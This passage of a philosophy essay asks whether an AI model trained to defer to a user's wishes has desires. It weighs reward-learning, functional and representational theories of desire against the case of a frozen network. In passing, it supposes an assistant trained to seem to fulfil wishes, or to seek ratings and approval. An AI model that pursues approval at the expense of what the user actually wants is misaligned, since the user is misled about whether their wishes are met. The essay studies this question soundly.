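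It is also hard to say whether the assistant judges anything good. It may rank a taxi above a bus because the taxi is more likely to fulfil Ana's wish, but a satnav ranks routes by speed without judging that arriving sooner is good. The assistant would need to judge that fulfilling her wish was itself good. Training could make it say this, and perhaps use that judgment when it plans. Even then, the judgment might not be a desire. Lewis argued that the strength of a rational agent's desire for something can't always equal its confidence that the thing is good, because beliefs and desires should respond differently to new information. Several philosophers have defended other versions of the view that to desire something is to judge it good against his argument.

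According to T. M. Scanlon, someone has a desire if the thought of something keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently to reasons in favour of it. Networks can learn to pick out reasons. The characters in Smallville, the simulated town, consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new. But a language model on its own has trouble meeting the "insistently" condition, because it only produces text when it receives some. Training can teach the assistant what to attend to, but to make the thought of Ana's lunch come back at eleven in the morning, engineers would also have to add a program that keeps prompting the model.

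Desire also draws attention to information, even information with no practical use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game and so notices news about the game, chances to get more news, and people talking about it. Nothing she learns will help the team. Training would teach the assistant to notice that a café had closed, because that affects where it should order. But suppose Ana badly wants her sister's play to get a good review. The assistant can't influence the critics, so checking the reviews early would gain it nothing unless Ana had asked for news of them. An assistant that checked anyway would resemble Katie, but training on outputs gives it no obvious reason to check.

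### Desire as a disposition to feel

Something that lacks one of the five features might still be a desire, if a desire needs to fill only enough of the role. But Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, think feeling matters more than the other features. They hold that to desire something is to be disposed to feel attracted to the prospect of it, or averse to the prospect of its not happening. These feelings are conscious, and they present what they are about in a positive or negative way. Nora can want tea while thinking about something else, as long as she has this disposition.

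They accept that a creature with no such feelings, an "affective zombie", could have states that motivate it exactly as ours motivate us. Their objection is that those states would not give it any *reason* to act:

1. Someone who desires something has at least some reason to pursue it.
2. She has a reason only if it would be rational for her, on reflection, to believe that she has one.
3. If she has only a disposition to act, as Radioman does, reflection will turn up nothing in favour of acting.
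4. So a bare disposition to act is not a desire.

Smithies and Weiss argue that a feeling of attraction would supply the reason. To show that feeling attracted to something is different from being motivated to get it, they adapt Lewis's example of a madman whose pain does not motivate him to get rid of it. We can imagine someone who feels attracted to pleasure but always acts to prevent it. If so, attraction must be something besides its effect on action.

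If Smithies and Weiss are right, an assistant without feelings has no desires, however general its deference is. Further training could give it desires only if the training also made it capable of feeling. The assistant's own reports would be poor evidence that it feels attraction, since a system trained on human writing can describe attraction whether or not it feels any.

But the third step is less convincing for the assistant than for Radioman. Turning on radios does nobody any good, so when Radioman reflects, he finds no reason to do it. When the assistant reflects on why it orders soup, it finds that Ana is hungry and asked for soup. Smithies and Weiss could answer that this reason comes from Ana's hunger and would apply to anyone who could help her, whatever they desired. That seems right, but then we can no longer argue that the assistant has no desire on the ground that it has no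 reason. We would need some other ground for thinking that desire requires feeling.

The first step is also open to doubt. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think someone could have a desire that moved her to act out of duty, without pleasure. And if we are asking only what explains the assistant's behaviour, it may not matter whether the state that explains it also gives the assistant a reason.

Chris Heathwood draws a similar distinction between wanting something in a merely behavioural sense and being "genuinely attracted" to it. He argues that getting what you want is good for you only if you are genuinely attracted to it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might not require feeling. An agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it acts because of reasoning towards its basic goals, and not because a chemical has hijacked that process, as in addiction. They add that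 a rote habit would not involve attraction by this test. The fixed-routine assistant would therefore fail, while the flexible one would pass if it reached its choices by reasoning about what would fulfil Ana's wishes. But *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire*, another talk abstract, points out that genuine desires might have an essential connection with conscious experience even if other desires do not, in which case the flexible assistant could have a desire but not a genuine one.

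Even a desire accompanied by some feeling may not amount to caring. Agnieszka Jaworska's *Caring and Internality* (2007) treats caring as a structured combination of emotions, emotional tendencies and desires that unfolds over time as circumstances change. Someone who cares about Ana is afraid when she is in danger, wants to help her, and is relieved when the danger passes. The emotions are easiest to distinguish from the desire to help when no help is possible. If Ana's flight hits a storm, a friend on the ground will worry until she lands, whereas an assistant that is only disposed to do what will fulfil her wishes has nothing to do. So we could accept the identity claim about desire and still deny that the assistant cares about her.

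### The dispute over language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's own argument concerns language agents, systems built like the characters in Smallville. They go through the leading theories of desire without defending any one, and conclude that almost all of them allow such agents to have desires. The best candidate for a character's desire is a sentence in its memory stating what it wants. Lewis's account suits these characters especially well, because the programmers designed those sentences to play the role that desires have in everyday psychology.

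That helps less with Ana's assistant, which has no such sentence. Its dispositions might be exactly like those of a character whose memory contained the sentence "You desire that Ana's wishes be fulfilled", and an interpretationist would treat the two alike. But on Lewis's account, we would have to find a state of the trained network that played the same role as that sentence.

Patrick Butlin replied to them in *The Agency in Language Agents* (2024). His first worry, according to his abstract on the philosophy directory PhilPeople, is that language agents may not be agents at all, because they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to the Sorbonne Université slides, he answers that an agent must be able to produce outputs that can be explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning that it changes in response to information about its goals so as to get better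 at reaching them. Butlin thinks that a basic language model is a borderline case. He counts chatbots trained on human ratings as agents, with the reservation that this training scores single replies rather than whole conversations. He also counts the characters in Smallville as agents, because their memories and stored goals let them learn what works.

Ana's assistant should qualify as well, but only partly because of its disposition. In the earlier paper *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argued that systems trained by reinforcement, on scores, are agents, while those trained by supervised learning, on examples of correct outputs, are not. Suppose engineers train a second network to copy the assistant's responses, and it ends up doing exactly what the assistant would do in every situation. By that earlier test, the original is an agent and the copy is not. If the test is right,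 no disposition to behave could be enough for a desire. The copy may do better under Butlin's later criterion, which also counts what a system learns from its notes while it is running, because a fully flexible copy would learn as much from its notes as the original.

Butlin agrees that the characters in Smallville represent their goals. He denies that this is enough for them to desire anything, since a goal can move an agent while remaining cut off from everything else that matters to it. So he adds two conditions:

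- Practical reasoning: the process that selects the agent's actions must count as succeeding or failing according to whether those actions serve its objectives.
- Coherence: the agent must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together.

The characters may fail the first condition because their language model was originally trained to predict the next piece of text. If a story is about someone who forgets his own party, a good predictor should make him forget it, even if that serves his goals badly. Perhaps the model also learned to choose actions that serve whatever goal it is given, but settling that requires studying what models have learned. Even that evidence might not end the dispute. Millière (2026) traces disputes about language models to deep philosophical disagreements about language and cognition, and people who agree on every fact about Smallville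 could still disagree about how much a desire requires.

Ana's assistant more plausibly meets the first condition. In his earlier paper Butlin, like Millikan and Papineau, traces functions to a history of learning or selection, and a function sets a standard by which a process succeeds or fails. If training gave the assistant's deference the function of fulfilling wishes, an order sent to a closed café fails by that standard as well as by Ana's. As before, the claim is weaker if the scores rewarded the assistant only for seeming to fulfil wishes.

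The second condition is harder to apply. Butlin says several processes help people's desires cohere. Common reward signals shape different desires, and frustration leads us to revise those that clash. Our activities strengthen some desires and let others fade, and we endorse some on reflection and repress others. The characters in Smallville have no such processes, because their designers fixed their goals and the characters reflect only on their memories.

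The assistant has some of this pattern. One score shaped how it deals with lunches, taxes and travel, so when Ana wants both an expensive lunch and a smaller food bill, it may have learned in training how to weigh them. But if the developers stop adjusting the network once training ends, frustration can still make the assistant give up on a café but can no longer change its ultimate aim of deferring.

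A system that wanted only one thing for its own sake would be an odd case for this condition. Butlin worries about goals that are isolated from an agent's other concerns, and a purely deferential assistant would have no other concerns. It would want Ana to have soup and to catch her train only because it wanted to defer. Either it satisfies the condition easily, or the condition applies only to agents that want several things.

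### Are Butlin's conditions independently motivated?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would ask whether anyone would have proposed these conditions without already wanting to exclude language agents. The first condition passes this test. An actor playing a waiter may bring Ana soup on stage just as a real waiter would. But he succeeds by being convincing, and if the script says the waiter drops the tray, he should drop it. Whatever we thought about AI, we would deny that he was serving her in order to feed her. The argument about Ana's assistant already allows for most of this, because a system disposed to do whatever it believes will fulfil her wishes would not drop the tray. The condition adds only that fulfilling her wishes must be the standard of success for the system's way of choosing.

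The second condition also has some independent support. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations coherent, and Shea (2025) makes unity of purpose a requirement of agency in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*. Butlin argued in a 2017 paper on psychology and neuroscience that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire, so he held that a desire requires more than a push towards action years before he wrote about language agents.

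None of this shows that a desire must have come from a process that promotes coherence. Suppose Ana wakes from a fever with a craving for pickled herring, which she has always hated. The craving fits badly with her other desires and no such process produced it, yet she plainly wants herring. Butlin could reply that her craving is at least open to revision, since she will probably stop wanting herring if it turns out to disgust her. That reply would make her present ability to revise the desire more important than its origin, a position closer to Shea's.

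But some desires hardly seem open to revision. A father may want his daughter to be safe, and keep wanting it through every disappointment and every conflict with his other aims. He changes his plans, just as the assistant changes cafés, but nobody concludes that he doesn't want her to be safe.

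## Desire as what drives learning from reward

The father's wish for his daughter's safety shapes his habits, though the wish itself may never change. Suppose he takes her hand on an icy step just as she slips, and she doesn't fall. From then on he reaches for her hand on ice without thinking. If he hadn't cared whether she fell, he would probably have learned nothing from it. Reward theorists think that driving this kind of learning is what makes a state a desire. On their view, action and pleasure are common effects of desire but not part of what it is.

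### What makes something a reward

The idea goes back to Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Butlin illustrates Dretske's account of action with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so a connection forms between that state and pecking. Dretske thinks the state now represents red pellets, and the bird pecks partly because of what the state represents. The account also needs to explain why pellets strengthened the connection when gravel would not have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held that desires determine which outcomes drive this kind of learning.

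Schroeder turned this into a full theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). The three faces are desire's connections with action, pleasure and reward, and he argued that only the connection with reward is essential. He defined a desire as "a representational capacity contributing to a reward or punishment signal", a formula that Neil the Ethical Werewolf (2005), in *Is "desire" a natural kind term?*, quotes in order to attack it. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), describe intrinsic desires as states of the brain that commonly cause impulses to act but need not. Their theory is:

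- To desire p intrinsically is to constitute p as a reward.

"Reward" here is a technical term for whatever triggers a kind of learning that makes the behaviour leading up to it more likely in similar situations. Nobody has to earn or enjoy a reward in this sense. Pober repeats Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back as his partner approaches. His partner smiles, and Juan's brain releases a positive learning signal, which makes him more likely to step back at such moments. According to the theory, Juan wants the smile, or more plausibly the approval it shows.

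This gives the reward theorist a way to tell desires from habits. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, describes Phong, who often leaves the refrigerator door open when he is hungry and is annoyed when he later finds the milk has gone off. He is disposed to leave the door open, but he doesn't want it open, because an open door is not a reward for him.

Schroeder's case for choosing reward over the other two faces is largely neuroscientific. A group of cells in the midbrain releases dopamine to areas that control movement, pleasure and attention, and he takes this reward system to be the common cause of desire's familiar effects. Tan describes an experiment in which Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001) played rats a tone and then stimulated these cells. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised to process that tone better, but not when the experimenters blocked the dopamine receptors there. Pleasure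 seems less central. In a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues, hospitalised heroin addicts pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine, but not for saline, even though they rated that dose as worthless in a separate test.

Pober notes that some researchers now doubt that these particular cells compute reward. He thinks the model of learning from prediction errors is still sound, and the theory of desire relies mainly on that model.

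### One update, worked through

The model compares the reward someone receives with the reward she expected. With r for the reward received and V for the reward expected, the learning signal δ is:

- δ = r − V

The learner then moves its expectation part of the way towards what happened. The new expectation is V + αδ, where α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose Ana tries a new café, expecting a reward of 0.4. The soup is excellent and she receives a reward of 1, so the signal is δ = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, her expectation rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, and she is now more likely to go back. If the soup is as good on her second visit, the signal is only 0.3 and her expectation rises to 0.85. If the soup is terrible on her third visit and she receives a reward of 0, the signal is −0.85 and her expectation drops to 0.425.

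In this example, Ana's desire for good soup explains why r was 1 when the soup was excellent. If she had no desire for soup or anything it brings, the same bowl would have given her no reward. She also keeps the desire once she has nothing left to learn. If V has reached 1 and the soup is as good as ever, δ is 0, but a bad bowl would still produce a negative signal. That is why Schroeder defines a desire as a capacity to contribute to such signals, a capacity someone can have while asleep.

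### Pober's revision

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong ones. He imagines Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them to please her host, and loves them. He also imagines Homer, who remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child. Homer's mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it much too sweet. If desire depends on received reward, Marge wanted frog legs all along and Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood. Arpaly and Schroeder could say that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober finds it more natural to say that Marge acquired a new desire and that Homer did want the Milky Way.

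His main argument is about timing. A desire has to move us before we get what we want, but received reward comes only once we have it. In an experiment by Schultz and colleagues (1992), monkeys earned apple juice by pressing the left of two levers when a light blinked. Early on, their dopamine cells became more active when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light and no longer to the juice. Pober's explanation is that the light raised the amount of reward the monkeys expected, and that this expectation is what moves an animal to act. So he proposes:

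- To desire p is to expect, through one's reward system, that p will be rewarding.

This expectation is not a belief. Homer's watering mouth is a sign of it, regardless of what he believes about chocolate. In the café example, Ana's desire would now correspond to V rather than r. More exactly, Pober identifies her desire for soup with a standing readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues that predict soup, such as the smell from the café door.

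Arpaly and Schroeder considered this option and rejected it because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies, following Bence Nanay, that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit because of how we use a representation, not what it represents. A desire can then have the same content as a prediction, as long as we try to make that content true instead of revising it when it turns out false.

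### The frozen network

Developers often train a network for a while and then leave its numbers fixed, which engineers call freezing it. Suppose they have done this to Ana's assistant. The reward theory then provides an argument against the identity claim:

1. A system desires p only if its own representations of p tend to produce a signal that drives its own learning.
2. During training, the scores came from a rater or a program outside the network.
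3. Since training ended, no score has changed the network.
4. So the network does not desire that people's wishes be fulfilled.

The disposition's breadth and flexibility don't support the claim here, because they describe what the assistant does in different situations and the first step is about what changes the assistant. However well it adapts to Ana's wishes, its numbers stay fixed, and nothing that happened to her lunch would change them.

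The reward theorist can call this deference a skill rather than a habit. When Ana learned to ride a bicycle, her wish not to fall helped to teach her. The resulting skill adapts to wet roads and headwinds, but nobody would call it a desire. The assistant's deference looks like a skill too, except that the outcomes that shaped it were rewarding to somebody other than the assistant, or to nobody.

### Four ways to put the learning back

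One response is to treat the network and its trainer as a single system. Human learning also involves separate parts. On Schroeder's model, the representations are mostly in the cortex, the dopamine cells are in the midbrain, and much of the learning happens elsewhere. We still treat Ana as a single system, even though her cortex doesn't compute its own rewards. But those parts belong to one person for life, whereas a developer can use the same scoring program on a hundred networks and later disconnect it from all of them.

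If Ana does the scoring, the combined system includes her, so naturally something in it wants her wishes fulfilled. If she scores after eating the soup, something close to fulfilment drives the learning, but if a stranger scores the assistant's messages without seeing the soup, the stranger's approval drives it. In both cases the desire belongs to the larger system, and the frozen network lacks it once the developers disconnect the trainer.

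A dog's trainer is also outside the dog, but the trainer only supplies the biscuit, and the dog's own brain makes it a reward. To be like the dog, the assistant would need something inside it that makes what its trainers supply a reward.

Tan thinks some machines learn from reward in this way and so can plausibly have desires. His example is a program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart. One part, the actor, pushes the cart forwards or backwards. Another, the critic, estimates how much reward each push will bring and corrects itself using the difference between the actual and the estimated reward.

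Engineers usually discard the critic after training, since the actor can work without it. But suppose Ana's assistant keeps its critic, and the critic's estimate rises when the café confirms her order. Pober's theory makes this a more promising case of desire than Schroeder's does, because it locates desire in expected reward. Yet Pober also requires that the cue be a basis for learning, and a frozen network learns nothing from the critic's estimate. Tan's version is more lenient, since he says that constituting something as a reward means producing a learning signal, whether or not any learning follows. But it is hard to say what makes a number in a frozen network a learning signal if nothing in the network can learn from it. One could say that it was used as one during training, but then it would count as a learning signal because of its history, not its present role.

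The estimate might still guide action. Butlin describes a system that plays Atari games by choosing whichever action has the highest estimated value. After freezing, its estimates no longer change, but they still determine every move. Pober ties desire to expected reward because expected reward motivates action, and in this system it still does. So although his definition excludes the frozen player, his main reason for adopting that definition seems to favour including the player. The player would want a high game score, since that is what its estimates are about. An assistant built the same way would want high ratings, unless the developers had made the reward depend on whether Ana got what she wanted.

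A frozen assistant can also learn within a conversation. If Ana writes that the miso was too salty, her message becomes part of the input and the assistant orders something less salty the next day. It isn't clear that this is learning from reward, since the assistant may simply have learned a fact about Ana, as it might learn her address.

To tell the two apart, we could look for learning that goes against what the assistant believes. In a 1948 experiment that Tan describes, B. F. Skinner fed caged pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did. One began walking round its cage and another began pushing its head into a corner, apparently because food had happened to follow. Suppose the assistant greets Ana in French on the morning she gets a promotion, and she replies with warm thanks for everything. If it then greets her in French every day, even though it knows she doesn't like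 this, her thanks have reinforced the greeting as food reinforced the pigeons' movements. Such a habit would be evidence of reward learning, but it would also make the assistant less flexible and so worse at deferring.

Learning from reward can avoid superstition. Butlin describes programs that record what tends to follow each action and how rewarding each situation is, then look several steps ahead before choosing. An assistant could keep such a record in its notes and use it to learn which of its actions lead to the outcomes it counts as good. Earlier training would have fixed which outcomes those are, much as evolution presumably gave the bird its taste for pellets. This seems to me the best of the four responses, because both the reward and the learning would be inside the system. If the assistant counts a report that Ana enjoyed her lunch as the good outcome, it wants something like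 fulfilment, and if it counts her thanks, it wants approval, though either desire might last only as long as the notes.

The last option is to let the network keep learning. Developers could collect Ana's ratings and retrain the assistant every Friday. But the reward would still come from outside, so this helps only if we count the trainer as part of the system, and Ana's approval would again drive the learning. This option would also make desire depend on whether the assistant will be retrained. Suppose two copies of the assistant are identical on Tuesday, but the developers will retrain only one of them. Both order the miso for the same reasons, so it is hard to believe that only the copy due for retraining wants Ana to have it.

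### What the training selected for

Some philosophers think past learning matters to whether a state is a desire, even if the learning has stopped. Millikan and Papineau take a desire to be a state with the function of producing certain actions. Butlin adopts a theory from biology on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait is there. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for that effect. Training similarly preserves the combinations of numbers that have the right effects and changes the others.

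Freezing the network doesn't erase that history. A heart would keep its function if evolution stopped tomorrow, and so would the assistant's deference if training stopped. These theories can therefore attribute a desire to the frozen network, while the reward theory cannot. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function, which is a problem for these theories. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people is not the leak's function. Following Shea, he excludes such cases by recognizing only functions that arise from a few processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback, and the assistant's training is one of these processes.

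Butlin then argues that a system can have a function without having a goal. His example is AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, a program gave it an image, compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin attributes this to two features of supervised learning. The feedback specifies the correct output, and the output doesn't affect which image comes next. AlexNet therefore can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what will follow from it.

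In reinforcement learning, the feedback says only how well things went, and each action affects what the system faces next. So a system can learn to do something that brings no reward in itself. One common method uses a version of the learning signal that includes the value of the next situation:

- δ = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in situation s, R is the immediate reward, and Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the resulting situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

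Suppose the assistant values asking Ana a question at 0.5. Asking earns no score, so R is 0, but her answer leads to a position where the assistant's best action is worth 0.9. With γ set to 1, the signal is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the assistant learns to value asking more because of what it leads to. Butlin holds that a system formed this way has a goal, and that it keeps the goal after freezing because its actions still result from that kind of learning. He admits that one could reserve the word "agent" for systems that can still learn, but prefers to judge an action by what caused it.

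This also explains why he denies that the assistant's supervised copy is an agent. The copy learned which outputs were correct, but only the original's training was sensitive to why they were correct. He says that describing the copy in terms of means and ends would be "merely an interpretative gloss". Someone who thinks desire depends only on present dispositions will see his denial as a reason to reject the account.

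The account supports the identity claim less than it seems to, partly because, as Butlin notes, chatbot training scores single replies. If Ana's next request doesn't depend on the reply, the assistant can learn to choose early words for the sake of later ones, but not to plan across a week of lunches. Any goal it acquires will concern the reply. By this standard, a goal about Ana's lunches would require training on longer tasks in which what the assistant did on Monday affected what it faced on Tuesday.

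Butlin himself states the other limit, which is that he does not mean his account of goals to explain the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals. A system could meet his conditions by learning fixed responses that usually lead to reward, and then keep sending orders to a café that has closed. Reinforcement learning may therefore be enough for a goal in his sense, but to tell whether the assistant's deference is more than a habit, we still have to look at how flexible it is.

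### Wanting without being able to learn

Of these views, the reward theory is the strictest about frozen systems, and many people will think it too strict. Suppose Ana's uncle has an illness that destroys his ability to learn from reward. He can't acquire new tastes or skills, and good and bad outcomes no longer change what he is inclined to do. But he still asks for tea every afternoon, smiles when it comes and complains when it doesn't. It seems obvious that he wants tea. If he can want things without being able to learn from reward, then the assistant's fixed numbers don't prove that it has no desires.

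A reward theorist might first reply that the uncle's brain may still produce reward signals, and that the illness only stops them from having their usual effects. Then he still constitutes tea as a reward, in Tan's lenient sense. If the illness has destroyed the signals as well, he may not be able to ask for tea. In its most severe form, Parkinson's disease kills the dopamine cells that contribute to action and leaves patients completely paralysed. According to Tan, they can't overcome the paralysis by reflecting on what it would be best to do.

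The review of *In Praise of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that this evidence shows only that desires need the dopamine system to produce action. Some desires, such as those that come from judgments about what would be best, might be located outside that system.

The deeper reply is that desire is a natural kind, a category in nature whose essence we have to discover. Tan compares it with gold and water. People could recognise water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and many philosophers agree that it wouldn't be water. Similarly, we recognise desires by their effects on action and feeling, but they may turn out to be a reward-learning mechanism. A state that had the same effects without the mechanism would then only resemble a desire.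 That would be true of the uncle's state, if he really has no reward signals, and of the assistant's.

Accepting this reply means giving up a good deal of common sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody learns what a desire is by learning about reward. The theory even implies that a creature unable to move or feel anything could want sunny days, as long as it represented them and learned from them in the right way. A reviewer of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks his argument confuses two senses of "reward". In the ordinary sense, rewarding people means giving them something they want, often because they have earned it. In the psychologist's sense, a reward is anything that reinforces behaviour. A theory of reinforcement explains desire only if these are the same thing. The two senses are especially far apart for machines,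 because engineers use "reward" for a number in a training program, and nothing about that number implies that the network wants it.

Even if human desires are a natural kind, the comparison with water may not extend to machines, because "desire" may work more like "clock". A sundial and a quartz watch have almost nothing in common inside, but both are clocks because both tell the time. *Desire's Own Reasons* takes a view closer to this, treating desire as a cluster of components without identifying it with its basis in the brain. If "desire" works like "clock", finding reward learning in the human brain would show how people come to have desires, but not what a machine must have in order to desire something.

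Arpaly and Schroeder's own standard for natural kinds also makes the extension doubtful. They count something as a psychological kind if scientists find it useful for explaining, predicting and controlling psychological phenomena. The reward system may well meet this standard in people and rats. But a scientist couldn't use learning signals to predict what the frozen assistant would do next, because it has none. She would need to find out what inside the network makes it search for a second café, and whether the same thing makes it stay silent about Ana's surprise party. If one state caused both, the reward theorist could still refuse to call it a desire, but it would explain most of what we wanted the word "desire" to explain.

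## Desire as a state that represents its goal

Many philosophers accept the representation requirement, the condition that a desire must include an internal state that stands for the thing desired and helps to cause behaviour. Suppose a single state makes the assistant both look for a second café and keep quiet about the surprise party. These philosophers would call it a desire only if it stood for Ana's getting what she wants and steered the assistant towards that. The state might instead link what the assistant knows about Ana to what it does without standing for anything.

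### Why a goal might need a representation

Jerry Fodor gave the requirement its best-known form in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations in the head. On this view, someone who believes that Ana has soup and someone who wants her to have soup each have a mental sentence with the same meaning, but the first uses it as a belief and the second as a desire. Philosophers often picture a "belief box" and a "desire box" that can hold the same sentences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, warn that the boxes stand for different relations a thinker can have to one representation, not for places where the mind stores things.

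This picture explains why anyone who can believe that Ana has soup can also doubt it, hope for it or want it to be true. It also explains why, as Fodor stressed, anyone who can want Ana to repay her sister can want her sister to repay Ana. The two desires use the same parts in a different order. If they were only two dispositions, it would be less clear why anyone who can have one can have the other.

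Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum write mainly about belief, but they assume that an account of the other attitudes will fit theirs. Their central argument is about causes. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Similarly, the assistant's standing tendency to get Ana what she wants does nothing at noon until some event triggers it, and they think this event must be the activation of a representation. This strengthens Morillo's objection that a disposition to act would explain actions only trivially.

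An action-based theorist could follow Armstrong and identify the disposition with whatever underlies it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if this is a brain state, nobody has found a type of brain state that goes with a given belief. If it is a psychological state, they think the only available candidates are representations, so the disposition theorist would be accepting their view. A similar problem arises for the assistant. Engineers have a record of all its numbers, but we couldn't tell from a list of them what it had in common with a different network that served Ana just as well.

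Two experiments support Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view that people's representations affect their behaviour. In one, Jerome Bruner and colleagues (1956) asked people to sort playing cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of non-diamonds and non-hearts, although the piles were the same. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that people in the slower group first recognised a card as a spade and then had to translate this into "non-diamond and non-heart".

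Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith (1959) had people turn knobs for a long time and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was fun. The people paid $1 later reported liking the task more, the opposite of what a simple theory of reinforcement predicts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that people who had lied for $1 could not reconcile the lie with their belief that they were good, so they unconsciously came to believe that the task had been fun and that they had not lied.

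A disposition theorist can describe both results but has more trouble explaining them. Still, the results show how human attitudes work, and a machine's may work differently. Suppose engineers gave one copy of the assistant the instruction "give Ana what she wants" and another the instruction "leave none of Ana's wishes unfulfilled". If the second copy were slower, the wording would explain why. But that would explain how well each copy pursued an aim we had already attributed to both. It would not show that a system must represent its aim to have it.

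### Block's machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a better reason to look inside the assistant. Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and replies with its next line. The machine would seem as intelligent as its programmers, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster.

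The enormous list with a separate entry for every case is a machine of this kind. Nobody could build it, but Block needs it only to be possible. If such a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Desire seems to depend partly on this too.

However, the machine supports the representation requirement less than it may seem to. It has no state that represents Ana's getting what she wants, but it also lacks a single cause of many acts, which Lewis's account requires. So we can deny that it wants anything because it lacks such a cause, without requiring that the cause represent anything.

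### Can a system want something that it doesn't represent?

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, accuses representationalists of mistaking a cartoon sketch of the mind for the real thing. He raises three problems about stored beliefs, and each has a counterpart for desires:

- Which representation causes an action? When the assistant orders lunch, it might be acting on a representation of Ana having soup, having low-salt soup, or having low-salt soup by one o'clock.
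- Which representations does a system store? The assistant presumably wants Ana's soup to contain no bleach, but it would be odd if it stored a separate goal for every poison.
- What about cases in between? Training changes the network a little at a time, and there may be no single adjustment at which it began to want Ana's wishes fulfilled.

Schwitzgebel compares his profiles of dispositions to personality traits. In *industrial grade realism about beliefs* (2019), he writes that nobody supposes an extravert must have an internal switch set to "E". He also imagines aliens who learn our languages, tell stories, make discoveries, and feel surprise and doubt. As Ludwig summarizes Schwitzgebel's argument in *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, we would know that these aliens had beliefs without knowing anything about their inner workings.

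Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that what a mind stores is a question for experiments. If someone has stored the belief that there are eight planets but has to infer that there are fewer than 127, she should usually take longer to agree with the second claim. This test would be hard to run on the assistant, because a typical language model does about the same amount of computation for each word it produces. Researchers would have to look inside the network for the difference between stored and inferred beliefs.

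Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that in cases in between, a thinker can have only partial access to a representation she has stored, or can store representations in separate fragments. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a nearby railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three because he didn't bring them together. The assistant might similarly have one goal for Ana's lunches and another for her money. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, defends representationalism partly by pointing out that people store beliefs in many formats. If that is true of goals too, the assistant's goal could be something like a scale on which better lunches for Ana rank higher, rather than a sentence.

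These replies make the representation requirement more flexible, but they don't show that the aliens would need to meet it. We might well take back our claim that the aliens had beliefs if we found out that they worked like Block's machine, but we would have much less reason to do so if we found only that they had nothing like sentences or scales in their heads. Our judgement seems to depend on whether their behaviour has a suitable common cause.

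Dennett offered a more specific counterexample in an essay in *Brainstorms* (1978). He had heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". We could just as naturally say that the program wants to get its queen out early. The remark was useful and apparently true, yet no line of the program had this meaning. The program represented many things about the game, and its tendency to bring the queen out early emerged from how these representations worked together.

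Fodor answered that a representational theory covers only mental states that help to cause behaviour. The program's evaluations of particular positions caused its moves, and the programmer's remark only summed up the result. That seems right about this program. If it moved its queen early just because those moves scored well, it would not have given up a pawn to free the queen when doing so scored poorly. It tended to make a certain kind of move but lacked the flexibility that the belief-sensitive formula requires. Dennett's program therefore shows that we can usefully talk of wanting where nothing represents the goal. A fully flexible assistant, however, would try whatever it believed would get Ana what she wanted, and we would need to explain how it did so.

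### Where the goal would be

Ana writes that she wants less salt. For the assistant to act on this, some state inside it has to vary with what she wants and affect what it orders. So it must represent the particular wish. What else it needs is less clear, because engineers could end up with either of two designs:

- Explicit design: the network represents "Ana wants less salt" and also "let Ana's wishes be fulfilled". It combines them to reach "let Ana have less salt".
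- Wired design: the network represents "Ana wants less salt", and its numbers take it directly from there to "let Ana have less salt". The general goal exists only in this connection.

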